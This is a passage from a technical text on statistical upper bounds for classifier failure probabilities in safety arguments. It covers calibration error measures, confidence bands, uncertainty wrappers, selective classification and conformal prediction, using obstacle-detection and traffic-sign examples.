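Developers may reply that the classifier has a low expected calibration error (ECE), the measure that Petej used to compare calibration methods. They calculate it from $N$ test cases, grouped by the classifier's confidence in its answer. If group $j$ has $n_j$ cases, an average confidence of $\mathrm{conf}_j$ and a share $\mathrm{acc}_j$ of correct answers, then

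$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{j} \frac{n_j}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_j - \mathrm{conf}_j\big|$$

A low ECE limits how wrong the average calibrated error probability can be. Ghandwani and colleagues note that this average differs from the true failure probability by at most the true calibration error. If the average is 0.0004 and the calibration error is known to be at most 0.03, the failure probability is at most 0.0304.

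An expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.03 is a good result for many models. In the tests of small language models, Platt scaling reduced one model's ECE from 0.687 to 0.030. But an error of 0.03 is sixty times the limit of 0.0005 for the obstacle classifier. To meet that limit, the developers would have to prove that the calibration error is smaller than 0.0005.

The ECE also gives little weight to the calibration errors that matter most. Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026) point out in *Beyond ECE* that the ECE counts a gap of 0.05 between confidence and accuracy the same at every confidence. If the classifier is overconfident by 0.05, its error probability rises from 45% to 50% at a confidence of 0.55, but doubles from 5% to 10% at a confidence of 0.95.

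Martin-Maroto and colleagues propose the calibrated size ratio, in which each wrong answer counts as 1 divided by the error probability that the classifier assigned to it. The ratio is the total divided by the number of cases, and it is 1 on average for a calibrated classifier. In a test of 1,000 cases, one error made with a confidence of 0.9999 adds 10 to the ratio, a clear warning, but changes the expected calibration error (ECE) by at most about 0.001. They prove that the ratio can be arbitrarily high while the ECE stays below $1/N$.

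They then trained a common type of classifier based on decision trees on 15 datasets. They called the confidence values risky if the ratio was more than one standard deviation above 1, which happened on 6 datasets without calibration, 3 with Platt scaling and 11 with isotonic regression. About two of the 15 would exceed this threshold by chance even with perfect calibration, so the result for Platt scaling is unremarkable. Isotonic regression did badly because it produced probabilities of exactly 1, and a single later error among those predictions makes the ratio enormous.

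The measured ECE is an uncertain estimate. *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (Gruber and Buettner, 2022) shows that it tends to be too high on small test sets, especially for well-calibrated models. For example, a program that gives every toss of a fair coin a 50% chance of heads is perfectly calibrated, but its measured ECE over 100 tosses is 0.04 on average. Grouping answers by confidence can also hide errors. Suppose half the answers in a group have a confidence of 0.91 and are right 99% of the time, while the other half have a confidence of 0.99 and are right 91% of the time. The errors cancel, so the group contributes zero to the ECE.

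With more than two classes, the ECE leaves out even more, because it covers only the class with the highest predicted probability. Gruber and Buettner prove that, with ten classes, the ECE and several related measures can all be zero while a stricter measure, which compares all ten predicted probabilities with the true ones, is at least 0.94. The stricter measure can be at most about 1.41.

### Confidence bands for the calibration curve

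Defenders of calibration can accept these points and add the missing uncertainty with confidence bands, which contain the true calibration curve at a chosen confidence level. The edge of such a band is a real bound, but its usefulness depends on the band's assumptions and width.

Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues (2022) build a band from Clopper-Pearson bounds in *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions*. They assume that the images are independent and that the true probability of an obstacle never falls as the score rises. They sort the images by score and calculate bounds from every run of neighbouring images. The highest-scoring image in a run is at least as likely to contain an obstacle as the others, so the run's lower bound holds for that image and for every image with a higher score. Similarly, the upper bound holds for the lowest-scoring image in the run and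 for every image with a lower score. At each score, they keep the tightest lower and upper bounds that apply.

A calibration set with $N$ different scores contains $N(N+1)/2$ runs, each with two bounds, and any of these bounds could be wrong by chance. The method therefore divides the permitted 5% chance of error equally among all $N(N+1)$ bounds, which makes each bound looser. The whole curve then lies inside the band with a probability of at least 95%.

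The image with a score of 10 in the ten-image example shows what the different methods can support:

| Method | Error probability at a score of 10 | What the number is |
|---|---|---|
| Isotonic regression | 0 | Estimate |
| Platt scaling | 0.22 | Estimate |
| Logistic regression with an interval | 0.63 | Approximate 95% limit, if the true curve is a sigmoid |
| Clopper-Pearson from the top two images | 0.78 | 95% bound, if both images have the same error probability |
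| Band of Dimitriadis and colleagues | 0.90 | 95% bound, if the true curve never falls |

The band is still wide with larger calibration sets. Suppose the classifier answers "obstacle" for 1,000 images with different scores and is right every time. The band's lowest upper bound on the error probability is then 0.0167, compared with 0.0030 for the classifier as a whole. Dimitriadis and colleagues state that the method needs at least 5,000 cases to be informative. They applied it to predictions of low birth weight, using a million American births as test data. For babies with a predicted probability of 5%, the true probability was between 4.6% and 6.7% at 95% confidence, so the upper bound was a third higher than the prediction.

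The assumption that the curve rises can also be false. For example, a dirty camera lens might cause some obstacle-free images to get extremely high scores. The band's upper edge may then fall below its lower edge, which would reveal the violation, but only if there are enough data. In simulations, Dimitriadis and colleagues detected the most severe violation in 1% of samples of 512 cases and in all samples of 4,096.

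Yang and Barber (2017), in *Contraction and uniform convergence of isotonic regression*, had earlier published a band that, even if the true curve falls in places, covers the rising curve closest to it. If the developers can limit how far the true curve ever falls, they can widen the band by that amount to cover the true curve as well. The method works for many kinds of measurements, not only yes-or-no outcomes, so it cannot exploit the low variance of rare failures. Dimitriadis and colleagues adapted it to yes-or-no outcomes and proved that the adapted band is never narrower than their own. With 1,000 different scores, the adapted band's upper edge is at least 0.09 above the lowest fitted error probability, which makes it useless for a limit of 0.0005.

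For Platt scaling, standard statistical software can calculate an interval for the fitted curve from the uncertainty in its two parameters. In the ten-image example, ordinary logistic regression estimates an error probability of 0.12 at a score of 10, with an approximate 95% upper limit of 0.63. This interval accounts for uncertainty about which sigmoid fits best, but not for the possibility that the true curve is not a sigmoid. Dimitriadis and colleagues tested an earlier method that also assumes a particular family of curves. It rarely reached its stated confidence level unless the true curve was S-shaped or the predictions were already calibrated.

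### Bounds on the calibration error

Developers can also calculate an upper bound on the calibration error and add it to the average calibrated error probability. *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2025) derives such a bound for classifiers with two classes. The bound holds for any sample size and any distribution of scores, but it requires an assumption about the true calibration curve. Earlier research showed that without one, the calibration error can be impossible to estimate accurately, however much data one collects, even if the curve is continuous. It is enough to assume that the curve never falls as the score rises. Developers who do not want to assume this can instead add a small random amount to each score before using it, which smooths the curve and hardly affects the classifier's performance.

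The bound is far too loose for rare failures. For a curve that never falls, one part of the formula for $n$ labelled cases is at least

$$2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted doubt. At 95% confidence, about 30 million labelled cases are necessary to bring this part alone down to 0.0005. By counting failures directly, the developers could support the same limit with about 6,000 cases and no misses.

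Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) provide a confidence interval for a version of the ECE that squares the gaps, in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*. Its confidence level is accurate only for large test sets. They also found that the bootstrap, a popular method that repeatedly resamples the test data, produces intervals that contain the true value less often than they should, particularly when the calibration error is small. They suggest that if an interval includes zero, developers can argue that their model is indistinguishable from a calibrated one on the given data. This is weak evidence for a safety argument, because a small test may fail to distinguish a badly calibrated model from a calibrated one.

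### What calibrated scores are good for

Calibrated scores are most useful for making decisions, such as when to brake. Silva Filho and colleagues show that calibration lets developers easily adapt the decision threshold to new conditions. If the training data had equal numbers of positive and negative cases, but positive cases are four times as common as negative ones in use, and both kinds of error are equally serious, the threshold should be 0.2. Without calibration, developers would have to search for a new threshold whenever the frequency of the cases or the seriousness of the errors changed.

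A system can also use a calibrated score to determine when to leave a decision to a person or another component. For this purpose, *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* prefers Platt scaling to isotonic regression, because Platt scaling keeps all the confidence levels separate, which allows a finer choice of threshold. The scores only select which questions the model answers. A separate calculation certifies how many it can answer while keeping its error rate below a limit, here 20%.

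The developers of the obstacle classifier can divide the work in the same way. They use the calibration set to adjust the scores and choose the braking threshold, then fix the classifier, calibration curve and threshold. Next, they count the misses on a new test set and calculate a Clopper-Pearson bound from the count. If the calibration was poor, the vehicle may miss more obstacles and fail the test, but the bound remains valid because it does not depend on the calibrated probabilities being right.

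## Bounding the error rate for groups of similar inputs

A bound for the whole classifier applies to its average error rate across all situations, but a vehicle always acts in one particular situation. The obstacle classifier misses far more obstacles at night than by day, so an operator who knows only the average will let the vehicle drive too fast at night and too slowly by day. With a separate bound for each situation, the vehicle could drive normally by day and slow down after dark.

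Developers can calculate such limits by sorting the test cases into groups and bounding the failure probability in each one. They can group the cases by the classifier's score or by circumstances such as rain. The vehicle must be able to assign each new image to a group, so "images that contain an obstacle" can't be one of the groups, because the vehicle can't reliably determine whether an image contains one. Most of the examples below therefore use a classifier that must give a reading for every speed limit sign, and every wrong reading counts as a failure.

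### Score bins with a shared confidence level

Suppose the developers test the sign reader on 10,000 independent signs from its operational profile, and it misreads 40. The 95% upper confidence bound on its overall failure probability is 0.0052. The developers then count the failures in each of four ranges of scores, called bins, which they chose before the test.

| Score | Signs | Misread | 95% bound for this bin alone | Bound with shared confidence |
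|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 or higher | 6,000 | 0 | 0.0005 | 0.0007 |
| 0.95 to 0.99 | 2,500 | 2 | 0.0025 | 0.0032 |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | 1,000 | 8 | 0.0144 | 0.0169 |
| Below 0.80 | 500 | 30 | 0.0805 | 0.0883 |

The number of failures in a bin follows a binomial distribution whose parameter is the average failure probability of the signs in that bin. The Clopper-Pearson bound therefore applies to each bin as it does to the whole test.

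Each bound in the fourth column has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one of the four is too low can reach about 19%. For the last column, the developers divided the permitted 5% by four and calculated each bound at 98.75% confidence. The chance that any of them is too low is then at most 4 × 1.25%, or 5%.

Dividing the allowed error probability $\alpha$ equally among $K$ bins loosens the bounds much less than dividing the data does. For a bin with $n_j$ cases and no failures, the bound is about $\ln(K/\alpha)/n_j$. With $\alpha = 0.05$, going from one bin to twenty only doubles the numerator, from 3.0 to 6.0. But if 20,000 failure-free cases fall evenly into the twenty bins, each bin has only 1,000 cases, and its bound is 0.006, compared with 0.00015 for the whole set.

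The developers must also choose the bins without looking at the failures they will count. If they moved a boundary afterwards so that a misread sign dropped out of the top bin, the bound for that bin would no longer have its stated confidence level.

### PAC confidence predictions

Park, Li and colleagues (2020) turned this procedure into a general method in *PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, where "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct". The method sorts answers into $K$ bins by score and calculates a two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval for the probability that an answer in each bin is correct. Each interval has a probability of at most $\delta/K$ of missing the true value, so all $K$ intervals contain their true values with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. A safety engineer would use the lower end of an interval, since one minus the lower end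 is an upper bound on the error probability in that bin.

The guarantee does not depend on the quality of the scores. If the scores are uninformative, the intervals will be much the same in every bin but still valid. The guarantee does require that the cases seen in use come from the same distribution as the calibration set.

Park and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with 20 bins, 20,000 calibration images and a confidence level of 99%. In all 20 bins, the interval contained the share of correct answers on separate test images. This reliability requires wide intervals. Even if a bin held 1,000 images and the network classified all of them correctly, the upper limit on its error probability would be 0.0083.

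Park and colleagues also used such bounds to combine a fast network with a slow one. The fast network answers when its score reaches a threshold, and otherwise the slow one does. The slow network alone had an error rate of 22.32%, and the combination was allowed two percentage points more, or 24.32%. When they set the threshold from the average accuracy in each bin, the error rate was 24.54%. With Clopper-Pearson bounds it was 23.26%, and the combination needed 32% fewer arithmetic operations than the slow network. On 10,000 test images, chance could explain the 0.22 points by which the first result exceeded the limit, but the methods without bounds also often exceeded it at other settings.

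### Cautious calibration

A valid bound for a bin can still be too low for some of the cases in it, as with the isotonic blocks in the simulation. Suppose that the failure probability of signs in a bin falls steadily from 1.8% at a score of 0.80 to 0.2% at a score of 0.95. The average is 1%, which is below the bound of 1.69%. But a sign with a score just above 0.80 has a failure probability of almost 1.8%, which is higher than the bound.

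Allikivi and colleagues designed cautious calibration to avoid this error. They assume that the failure probability never rises as the score rises. For each case, the method then calculates a separate bound from that case and the ones just below it:

1. Sort the calibration set by score and choose a window length $m$.
2. For the case in position $k$, count the failures $t_k$ among the $m$ cases that end with this one.
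3. Calculate the Clopper-Pearson bound for $t_k$ failures in $m$ cases, $U_k = \mathrm{Beta}^{-1}(1-\alpha;\; t_k+1,\; m-t_k)$, and assign it to position $k$ only.
4. Go through the bounds from the highest score to the lowest, and raise any bound that is lower than the one for a higher score.

The method works because every other case in the window has a score no higher than case $k$'s, and so a failure probability at least as high. The window therefore tends to contain at least as many failures as $m$ cases with case $k$'s failure probability would. Extra failures can only raise the bound, so the chance that $U_k$ is too low remains at most $\alpha$.

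The window must be long enough to give a low bound but short enough to exclude low-scoring cases that fail much more often. Allikivi and colleagues used a window of 2,000 of their 10,000 cases, which gives a bound of 0.0023 at 99% confidence if it contains no failures. The lowest 1,999 scores get no bound, so a vehicle would have to treat answers with scores that low as unreliable.

A more complex version computes a bound for every window length from 100 to 2,000 and keeps the most favourable one. Picking the best of many bounds would normally invalidate the confidence level. Allikivi and colleagues correct for this by simulating how the most favourable bound behaves at many known failure probabilities. In their example of a car that chooses its speed, this version led to better outcomes than the simple one. Both versions avoided the heavy losses that ordinary calibration can cause, but their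 average gain was lower.

Like the confidence band of Dimitriadis and colleagues, the method depends on the order of the scores. If glare makes the sign reader give high scores to wrong readings, the bounds for some high-scoring signs may be too low.

### Venn-Abers prediction

Venn-Abers prediction handles the uncertainty of calibration by giving two probabilities for each new case instead of one. The developers add the new case to their data, first as a negative and then as a positive, and train and calibrate the classifier again each time. According to Allikivi and colleagues, one of the two probabilities is well calibrated, but nobody knows which. The simplified version repeats only the isotonic regression, which is faster but loses this guarantee.

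In the ten-image example used to explain isotonic regression, the simplified version gives two obstacle probabilities for a new image with a score of 10. The probability is 1 if the image is added to the data as a positive and 2/3 if it is added as a negative. The error probability of the answer "obstacle" is therefore 0 or 1/3. Both are far below 0.78, the 95% upper bound from the top two images.

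More data do not narrow this gap in relative terms. If the highest block contains 1,000 correct answers and no errors, the larger number is about 0.001, a third of the 95% upper bound of about 0.003.

### Uncertainty wrappers

Demands can be grouped by operating conditions as well as by score. Rain, darkness and a dirty lens make errors more likely, and a vehicle can often detect these conditions with other sensors. Kläs and colleagues developed the uncertainty wrapper for this purpose. The program treats the classifier as a black box and gives each answer an upper bound on the probability that it is wrong.

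*A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) describes how the wrapper works. The developers list factors that affect the quality of the input, then use training data to build a decision tree. The tree sorts inputs by a series of questions, such as whether it is raining or whether a pedestrian is more than 15 metres away, and each series of answers ends in a "leaf". The algorithm chooses the questions so that error rates within a leaf are as similar as possible. The developers then sort fresh calibration data into the leaves, count the errors in each, and calculate an upper bound on each leaf's error rate. They need fresh data because the tree will partly reflect chance patterns in the training data. Another part of the wrapper estimates the probability that the vehicle has left its intended area of use, for example from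 its GPS position.

Engineers can read such a tree and check whether its questions make sense. However, the limits change abruptly between leaves, so pedestrians at 14.9 and 15.1 metres may get very different limits. Gerber and colleagues tried five smoother alternatives on simulated images of pedestrians, with 402,040 calibration cases and a confidence level of 99.99%. All five understated the error rate far more than the single tree did. The part of the Brier score due to understatement was less than 0.000001 for the tree and between 0.059 and 0.108 for the alternatives.

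#### A case study with traffic signs

In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) built a wrapper for a network that recognises German traffic signs. They used 1,307 series of images, each recorded as a car approached a sign. They added artificial rain, darkness, dirt and other defects to the images, in realistic combinations based on weather records and street locations.

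The network misclassified 7.89% of the test images. A majority vote over the images of a sign seen so far reduced the error rate to 5.57% on average, and to 3.69% by the tenth image. The wrapper's tree used the image defects and features of the earlier answers, such as the share that agreed with the current vote. Each leaf contained at least 200 calibration images, and Groß and colleagues calculated the bounds at 99.9% confidence. The lowest bound was 0.72% and applied to 65.9% of cases, so a vehicle could rely on those answers with a much lower error limit than the overall error rate of 5.57%.

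An assessor would have reservations about this limit because the confidence level applies to each leaf separately. The original tree had up to eight levels of questions, so it could have had as many as 256 leaves. With that many, the chance that at least one bound is too low could be as high as 26%.

The larger problem is that the calibration images are not independent. They came from only 392 series, each of which Groß and colleagues used under 28 sets of conditions. If the developers counted each series as one case, even a result with no errors would support no limit below 0.0175 at 99.9% confidence. A limit of 0.0072 requires at least 956 independent cases. Adding new weather to an existing series provides some information, but less than a new sign would. The wrapper's lack of measurable overconfidence on the test set is encouraging, but that set also had only 392 series and the same kinds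 of artificial defects.

A medical study suggests that this problem occurs in practice. Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, used wrappers to bound the share of each cell type in a blood sample. Their 2.3 million calibration cells came from only 33 samples. Even at 99% confidence, the ranges were too narrow for some test samples, and they name dependence between cells from the same sample as a possible cause.

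### Refusing uncertain cases

If the sign reader's score is too low, the vehicle can ignore the answer and keep to the lowest plausible speed limit. Researchers call this selective classification. Geifman and El-Yaniv developed a version for neural networks that bounds the error rate among accepted answers at a chosen confidence level.

For the sign reader, the developers might compare four thresholds in the test of 10,000 signs. The bounds in this table share a confidence level of 95%.

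| Lowest accepted score | Signs accepted | Misread | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 6,000 | 0 | 0.00073 |
| 0.95 | 8,500 | 2 | 0.00096 |
| 0.80 | 9,500 | 10 | 0.00208 |
| None | 10,000 | 40 | 0.00566 |

If the permitted error rate is 0.001, the developers can choose a threshold of 0.95, and the vehicle will ignore 15% of the answers.

The developers chose this threshold after seeing the failures, so they had to correct for the choice. An uncorrected 95% bound holds only for a threshold fixed in advance. One correction is to divide the permitted 5% chance of being wrong among all the candidate thresholds, though the bounds become loose if there are thousands of them. Geifman and El-Yaniv test fewer candidates by using a binary search, which repeatedly halves the range of possible thresholds. With 10,000 cases, the search takes about 14 steps, and each step gets a fourteenth of the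 5%. However, each threshold after the first depends on earlier results, so a list fixed in advance is easier to defend.

The developers can also avoid dividing the confidence by fixing the order of the thresholds, from the strictest to the most lenient, and testing each at the full 95% level. They stop at the first threshold that fails and use the one before it. They can select a threshold that violates the limit only if the first violating threshold in the list passes its test, which has a probability of at most 5%. For the sign reader, this procedure also selects 0.95.

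Park and colleagues search for their thresholds on the same calibration set they use to compute the bounds. Their formula divides the allowed probability of a wrong bound among the bounds for one threshold, but not among all the thresholds tried. Anyone reusing the formula in a safety argument should therefore confirm the chosen threshold on fresh data.

Refusing to answer is safe only if the fallback is safe, and it can make a system much less useful. Park and colleagues also tested a simulated indoor robot whose learned controller avoided collisions in only about 30% of runs. With a threshold that made it stop when it predicted danger, the robot met the target of 90% safe runs but reached its destination less often.

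### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction also derives a threshold from labelled cases, but its usual guarantee is weaker than that of an upper confidence bound. For example, the obstacle classifier is allowed to miss at most 5 obstacles in 10,000. To set its braking threshold, the developers collect $n$ images with obstacles, sort them by score, and use the $r$-th lowest score. The vehicle brakes if a new image scores at least this high.

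Carlevaro, Alamo and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Safety Regions Via Finite Families of Scalable Classifiers*, state a rule for choosing $r$. With a probability of at least $1-\delta$, the vehicle will miss at most a share $\varepsilon$ of future obstacles if

$$\sum_{i=0}^{r-1} \binom{n}{i}\, \varepsilon^{i} (1-\varepsilon)^{n-i} \le \delta$$

This is the Clopper-Pearson condition, with the $r-1$ images below the threshold counted as failures. For a limit of 0.0005 at 95% confidence, the developers can set the threshold at the lowest score among 5,990 obstacle images. They don't need to correct for choosing the threshold from the data, as long as they fix $r$ beforehand.

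Standard conformal prediction requires only that $r/(n+1)$ is at most $\varepsilon$, which ensures that the next obstacle scores below the threshold with probability at most $\varepsilon$. But *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) explains that this probability is taken over the random choice of both the calibration data and the new case. It is therefore an average over all the calibration sets the developers might have collected, although they have only one.

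With 9,999 obstacle images and a limit of 0.0005, conformal prediction permits the fifth-lowest score as the threshold. The true miss probability then follows a Beta distribution with parameters 5 and 9,995, by the same argument about uniform random numbers that explains the Clopper-Pearson formula. It averages 0.0005 but exceeds that limit for 44% of calibration sets. The stricter rule permits only the second-lowest score, which reduces this share to 4%. A safety argument for one particular vehicle needs the stricter rule because that vehicle will keep the same threshold for its whole life.

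Conformal prediction normally produces sets of possible answers, but an operator usually wants to know how likely a single answer is to be wrong. *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs et al., 2023) compared conformal prediction with the uncertainty wrapper and found the wrapper more reliable for single answers. A combination of both worked best for sets of answers.

### Why a single input has no useful bound

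Smaller groups describe the present situation more closely, but Barber proved that shrinking them until each contains a single image cannot work without assumptions about the data. The proof concerns intervals for the probability that a new case has a certain property, such as being misread by the sign reader. The interval only has to contain the true probability with a chance of at least $1-\alpha$, averaged over calibration sets and new cases, whatever the distribution of the data.

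A classifier might have a 0.3% chance of misreading each sign, or it might be certain to misread 0.3% of signs and certain to read the rest correctly. If the same image never occurs twice, no test can distinguish between these two situations. A valid interval must therefore also work in the second, where the true probability of a misreading is either 0 or 1 for each sign. This is the normal situation for a deterministic classifier, as in the urn model, where the colour of each ball is fixed.

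Barber also calculated how wide such intervals must be on average. If the probability is in fact 0.3% for every sign, the smallest possible average widths are:

| Confidence level | Smallest average width |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.03 |
| 99% | 0.15 |
| 99.9% | 0.83 |

These widths do not shrink as developers collect more data. Even at 95%, the width is ten times the probability, and at 99.9% the interval covers most of the range from 0 to 1. Barber also constructed a procedure that approaches these minimum widths when the true probabilities can be learned from enough data, so no other method could produce much narrower intervals.

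The result changes if inputs repeat. According to *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021), intervals can be narrow if the number of different inputs is much smaller than the square of the number of labelled cases. For 10,000 labelled cases, that means far fewer than 100 million different inputs. A sensor with a few hundred possible readings easily meets this condition, but a camera does not.

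A common response is to assume that similar images have similar error probabilities. *Towards Failure Detection With Statistical Guarantees* (Sammut, 2025) explains why this assumption usually fails for classification errors. In one of its examples, the measurements in two classes follow normal distributions centred on −1 and 1, and the classifier switches from one class to the other at 0.5. Suppose the classes are equally common and both standard deviations are 1. A measurement of 0.5 then has a 73% probability of belonging to the class centred on 1. The classifier is therefore wrong about 73% of the time just below 0.5, where it chooses the other class, and about 27% of the time just above. The error probability jumps even though the class probabilities change smoothly. The jump disappears only if the classifier switches exactly where the best possible classifier would, and developers cannot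 assume that it does.

Bounds for groups avoid the problem because many test cases can fall into the same group. Gupta and colleagues use this approach in *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020) to study calibration without distributional assumptions for a fixed division of the inputs. Sammut proves that with a fixed number of groups, the interval for each group narrows roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of cases in it. The intervals use Hoeffding's inequality, so Clopper-Pearson bounds would be much tighter for rare failures.

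The groups can still be informative. Sammut used one part of the data to form groups from a network's outputs and another to calculate an interval for each group's error probability. The network's overall error rate on ImageNet was about 20%. The interval ran from 0 to 1.3% in one group and from 38.8% to 84.6% in another. Suppose a system rejects every group whose upper limit exceeds a threshold. If a given group's true error probability is above that threshold, the system accepts the group with probability at most $\alpha$.

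One image can belong to several groups with different limits. A speed limit sign at night might belong to a night-time group with a limit of 2% and a score bin with a limit of 0.07%. Both limits can be correct, because each applies to the average error rate of its own group. The developers should therefore decide before the test which groups the vehicle will use, rather than let it pick the lowest limit for each sign. Groß and colleagues tested a similar shortcut, using the lowest limit from any image in a series. This understated the error rate, and of the other methods they tried, only multiplying the limits as if the images were independent understated it more.

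## Using the score distribution or the network's structure to tighten a bound

A Clopper-Pearson bound uses only the number of failures in a test, so an obstacle that the classifier barely detected counts the same as one it detected easily. Methods that use the classifier's scores, or knowledge of how the network works, can give a tighter upper bound from the same test, but each adds an assumption that needs to be justified in the safety argument.

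Suppose the obstacle classifier detects all 300 obstacles in a test, with scores that average four standard deviations above the threshold. The Clopper-Pearson bound at 95% confidence is about 0.01. If the scores follow a normal distribution exactly, the same test supports a bound of about 0.0001. But suppose 3 in 1,000 obstacles are of a kind the network never learned to detect, such as a fallen power cable. There is a 41% chance that none of the 300 images shows one, and the scores would then still look normally distributed. The actual failure probability would be about 0.003, which is thirty times the bound that assumes a normal distribution but still below the Clopper-Pearson bound.

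### Assuming normal scores

*Failure On Demand Analysis in the Case of Score Based Binary Classifiers* (Günther and Liggesmeyer, 2023) presents a method for classifiers that choose class 1 when the score is above zero and class 0 otherwise. Günther and Liggesmeyer assume that the scores of class 1 are independent and normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The classifier then misclassifies a member of class 1 with probability $\Phi(-\mu/\sigma)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$.

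Nobody knows $\mu$ and $\sigma$, so the method calculates a pessimistic limit for each from the mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ of $N$ test scores:

$$\mu_{\text{low}} = m - t_{N-1}(\gamma)\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{N}}, \qquad \sigma_{\text{high}} = s\,\sqrt{\frac{N-1}{\chi^2_{N-1}(\eta)}}$$

Here $t_{N-1}(\gamma)$ is the value that Student's t distribution exceeds with probability $\gamma$, and $\chi^2_{N-1}(\eta)$ is the value that a chi-squared distribution falls below with probability $\eta$. The first limit is wrong with probability $\gamma$ and the second with probability $\eta$. For normal data, $m$ and $s$ are independent, so both limits hold with probability $(1-\gamma)(1-\eta)$. If both hold and $\mu_{\text{low}}$ is positive, the failure probability is at most $\Phi(-\mu_{\text{low}}/\sigma_{\text{high}})$.

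Günther and Liggesmeyer then combine this bound and the remaining doubt into a single number, with the same worst-case formula that Bishop and colleagues used:

$$g(\gamma, \eta) = (1-\gamma)(1-\eta)\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\mu_{\text{low}}}{\sigma_{\text{high}}}\right) + 1 - (1-\gamma)(1-\eta)$$

The method searches for the values of $\gamma$ and $\eta$ that give the lowest $g$. It starts with both at 1/4 and adjusts them in turn until $g$ stops falling. To bound the opposite error, developers reverse the sign of every score and repeat the calculation for class 0.

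### The simulation and the breast cancer test

Günther and Liggesmeyer first checked the calculation on artificial, normally distributed scores, for many combinations of mean, standard deviation and sample size. The result was below the true failure probability in only about 6 of every million cases. The check does not show how well the calculation works when real scores are not normally distributed.

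They then trained a linear support vector machine on artificial data and another on the Wisconsin breast cancer data, which describe 683 tissue samples by nine features. They used half of the tissue samples for training and half for testing. The second classifier got 0.83% of the malignant samples and 4.5% of the benign ones wrong, rates that correspond to 1 error in 120 and 10 in 222.

With the malignant samples, for example, the fitted normal curve has a failure probability of 1.56%, which puts the mean 2.15 standard deviations above the threshold. With $\gamma$ at 0.4% and $\eta$ at 0.5%, the lower limit for the mean is 1.91 observed standard deviations above the threshold, and the upper limit for the standard deviation is 1.20 times the observed one. The bound is then $\Phi(-1.59)$, or 5.6%, and the combined doubt of 0.9% raises it to the reported 6.4%.

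A Clopper-Pearson bound can be turned into a single number in the same way, by choosing the confidence level that gives the lowest total. For 1 error in 120, the lowest total is 6.35%, from a bound of 5.45% at 99.05% confidence. Assuming normality therefore did not give a lower total for the malignant samples. The table shows the same comparison for the other tests.

| Test | Errors | Normal-score method | Clopper-Pearson as a single number |
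|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data, class 1 | 6 of 200 | 7.3% | 8.0% |
| Artificial data, class 0 | 4 of 200 | 9.8% | 6.6% |
| Artificial data, larger test, class 1 | 16 of 300 | 7.9% | 10.0% |
| Malignant samples | 1 of 120 | 6.4% | 6.3% |
| Benign samples (scores not normal) | 10 of 222 | 7.5% | 9.8% |

The second row does not necessarily count against the method, because the low error count may be due to chance. The fitted curve gave a failure probability of 4.3%, and at that rate a test of 200 would produce four or fewer errors about 7% of the time.

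Assuming normality can tighten the bound more than these results suggest. The method pairs the most pessimistic mean with the most pessimistic standard deviation, although a test is unlikely to be misleading about both at once. The noncentral t distribution gives an exact bound for the ratio $\mu/\sigma$. For the malignant samples, it gives about 4.8% as a single number. Stated as an ordinary 95% bound, it gives 3.0%, compared with 3.9% from Clopper-Pearson. The exact bound is the better choice for developers who can defend normality.

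### Three gaps in the derivation

The formula for $g$ is not a proven upper bound, even for normally distributed scores. The derivation gives an inequality containing the expected value of $\Phi(-\mu_{\text{low}}/\sigma_{\text{high}})$, which is its average over many repeated tests. Developers have only one test, so the method uses the value from that test. If the test happened to go unusually well, this value is too low. Günther and Liggesmeyer acknowledge that the bound loses its mathematical guarantee at this step, and they rely on the simulation instead.

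The method also chooses $\gamma$ and $\eta$ after seeing the data, picking the pair that gives the lowest result, but confidence levels hold for limits fixed in advance. Fixing both values beforehand would raise the result only slightly, because $g$ is nearly flat around its minimum. In the breast cancer test, fixing both at 0.5% would have given about 6.43% instead of 6.40%.

Finally, the derivation multiplies the expected bound by the probability that the limits hold, which wrongly treats the two as independent. The limits hold when the test scores were typical or unlucky, and those tests also give a high bound, so the product is slightly too small. Leaving out the factor $(1-\gamma)(1-\eta)$ in front of $\Phi$ corrects this and adds only about 0.05 percentage points in the example.

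The developers can avoid all three problems by fixing $\gamma$ and $\eta$ beforehand and reporting the bound and its confidence level separately. For the malignant samples, this gives a failure probability of at most 5.6% at 99.1% confidence, if the scores are normally distributed.

### How normal is normal enough?

The scores of the benign samples, however, failed the Jarque-Bera test, which checks whether data have the symmetry and tail weight of a normal distribution. The fitted curve gave a failure probability of 3.0%, while the observed rate was 4.5%. The method's result of 7.5% is well below the 9.8% from counting errors, but it depends on the false assumption that the scores are normally distributed, and Günther and Liggesmeyer call it unreliable.

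The malignant scores also passed the normality test, but with only 120 scores this is weak evidence. Failures happen in the tail, which contained only one malignant sample, so the test result depends mostly on the other 119. Comparing the number of errors the curve predicts with the number observed is also useful, but small test sets limit this check too. For the benign samples, the curve predicts 6.6 errors, but even if it were correct, 10 or more would occur by chance about 13% of the time.

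A better defence is to show why the scores should be normal. This is possible for a linear support vector machine whose inputs follow a multivariate normal distribution, because a weighted sum of such inputs is itself normal. No similar argument applies to a deep network that processes camera images. Günther and Liggesmeyer leave open how many real applications have nearly normal scores, and how close to normal is close enough.

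### Dividing the input space into cells

Dong and colleagues use a different kind of information, namely how the classifier behaves on inputs close to the ones in the data. They divide the input space into small cells and rewrite the failure probability as

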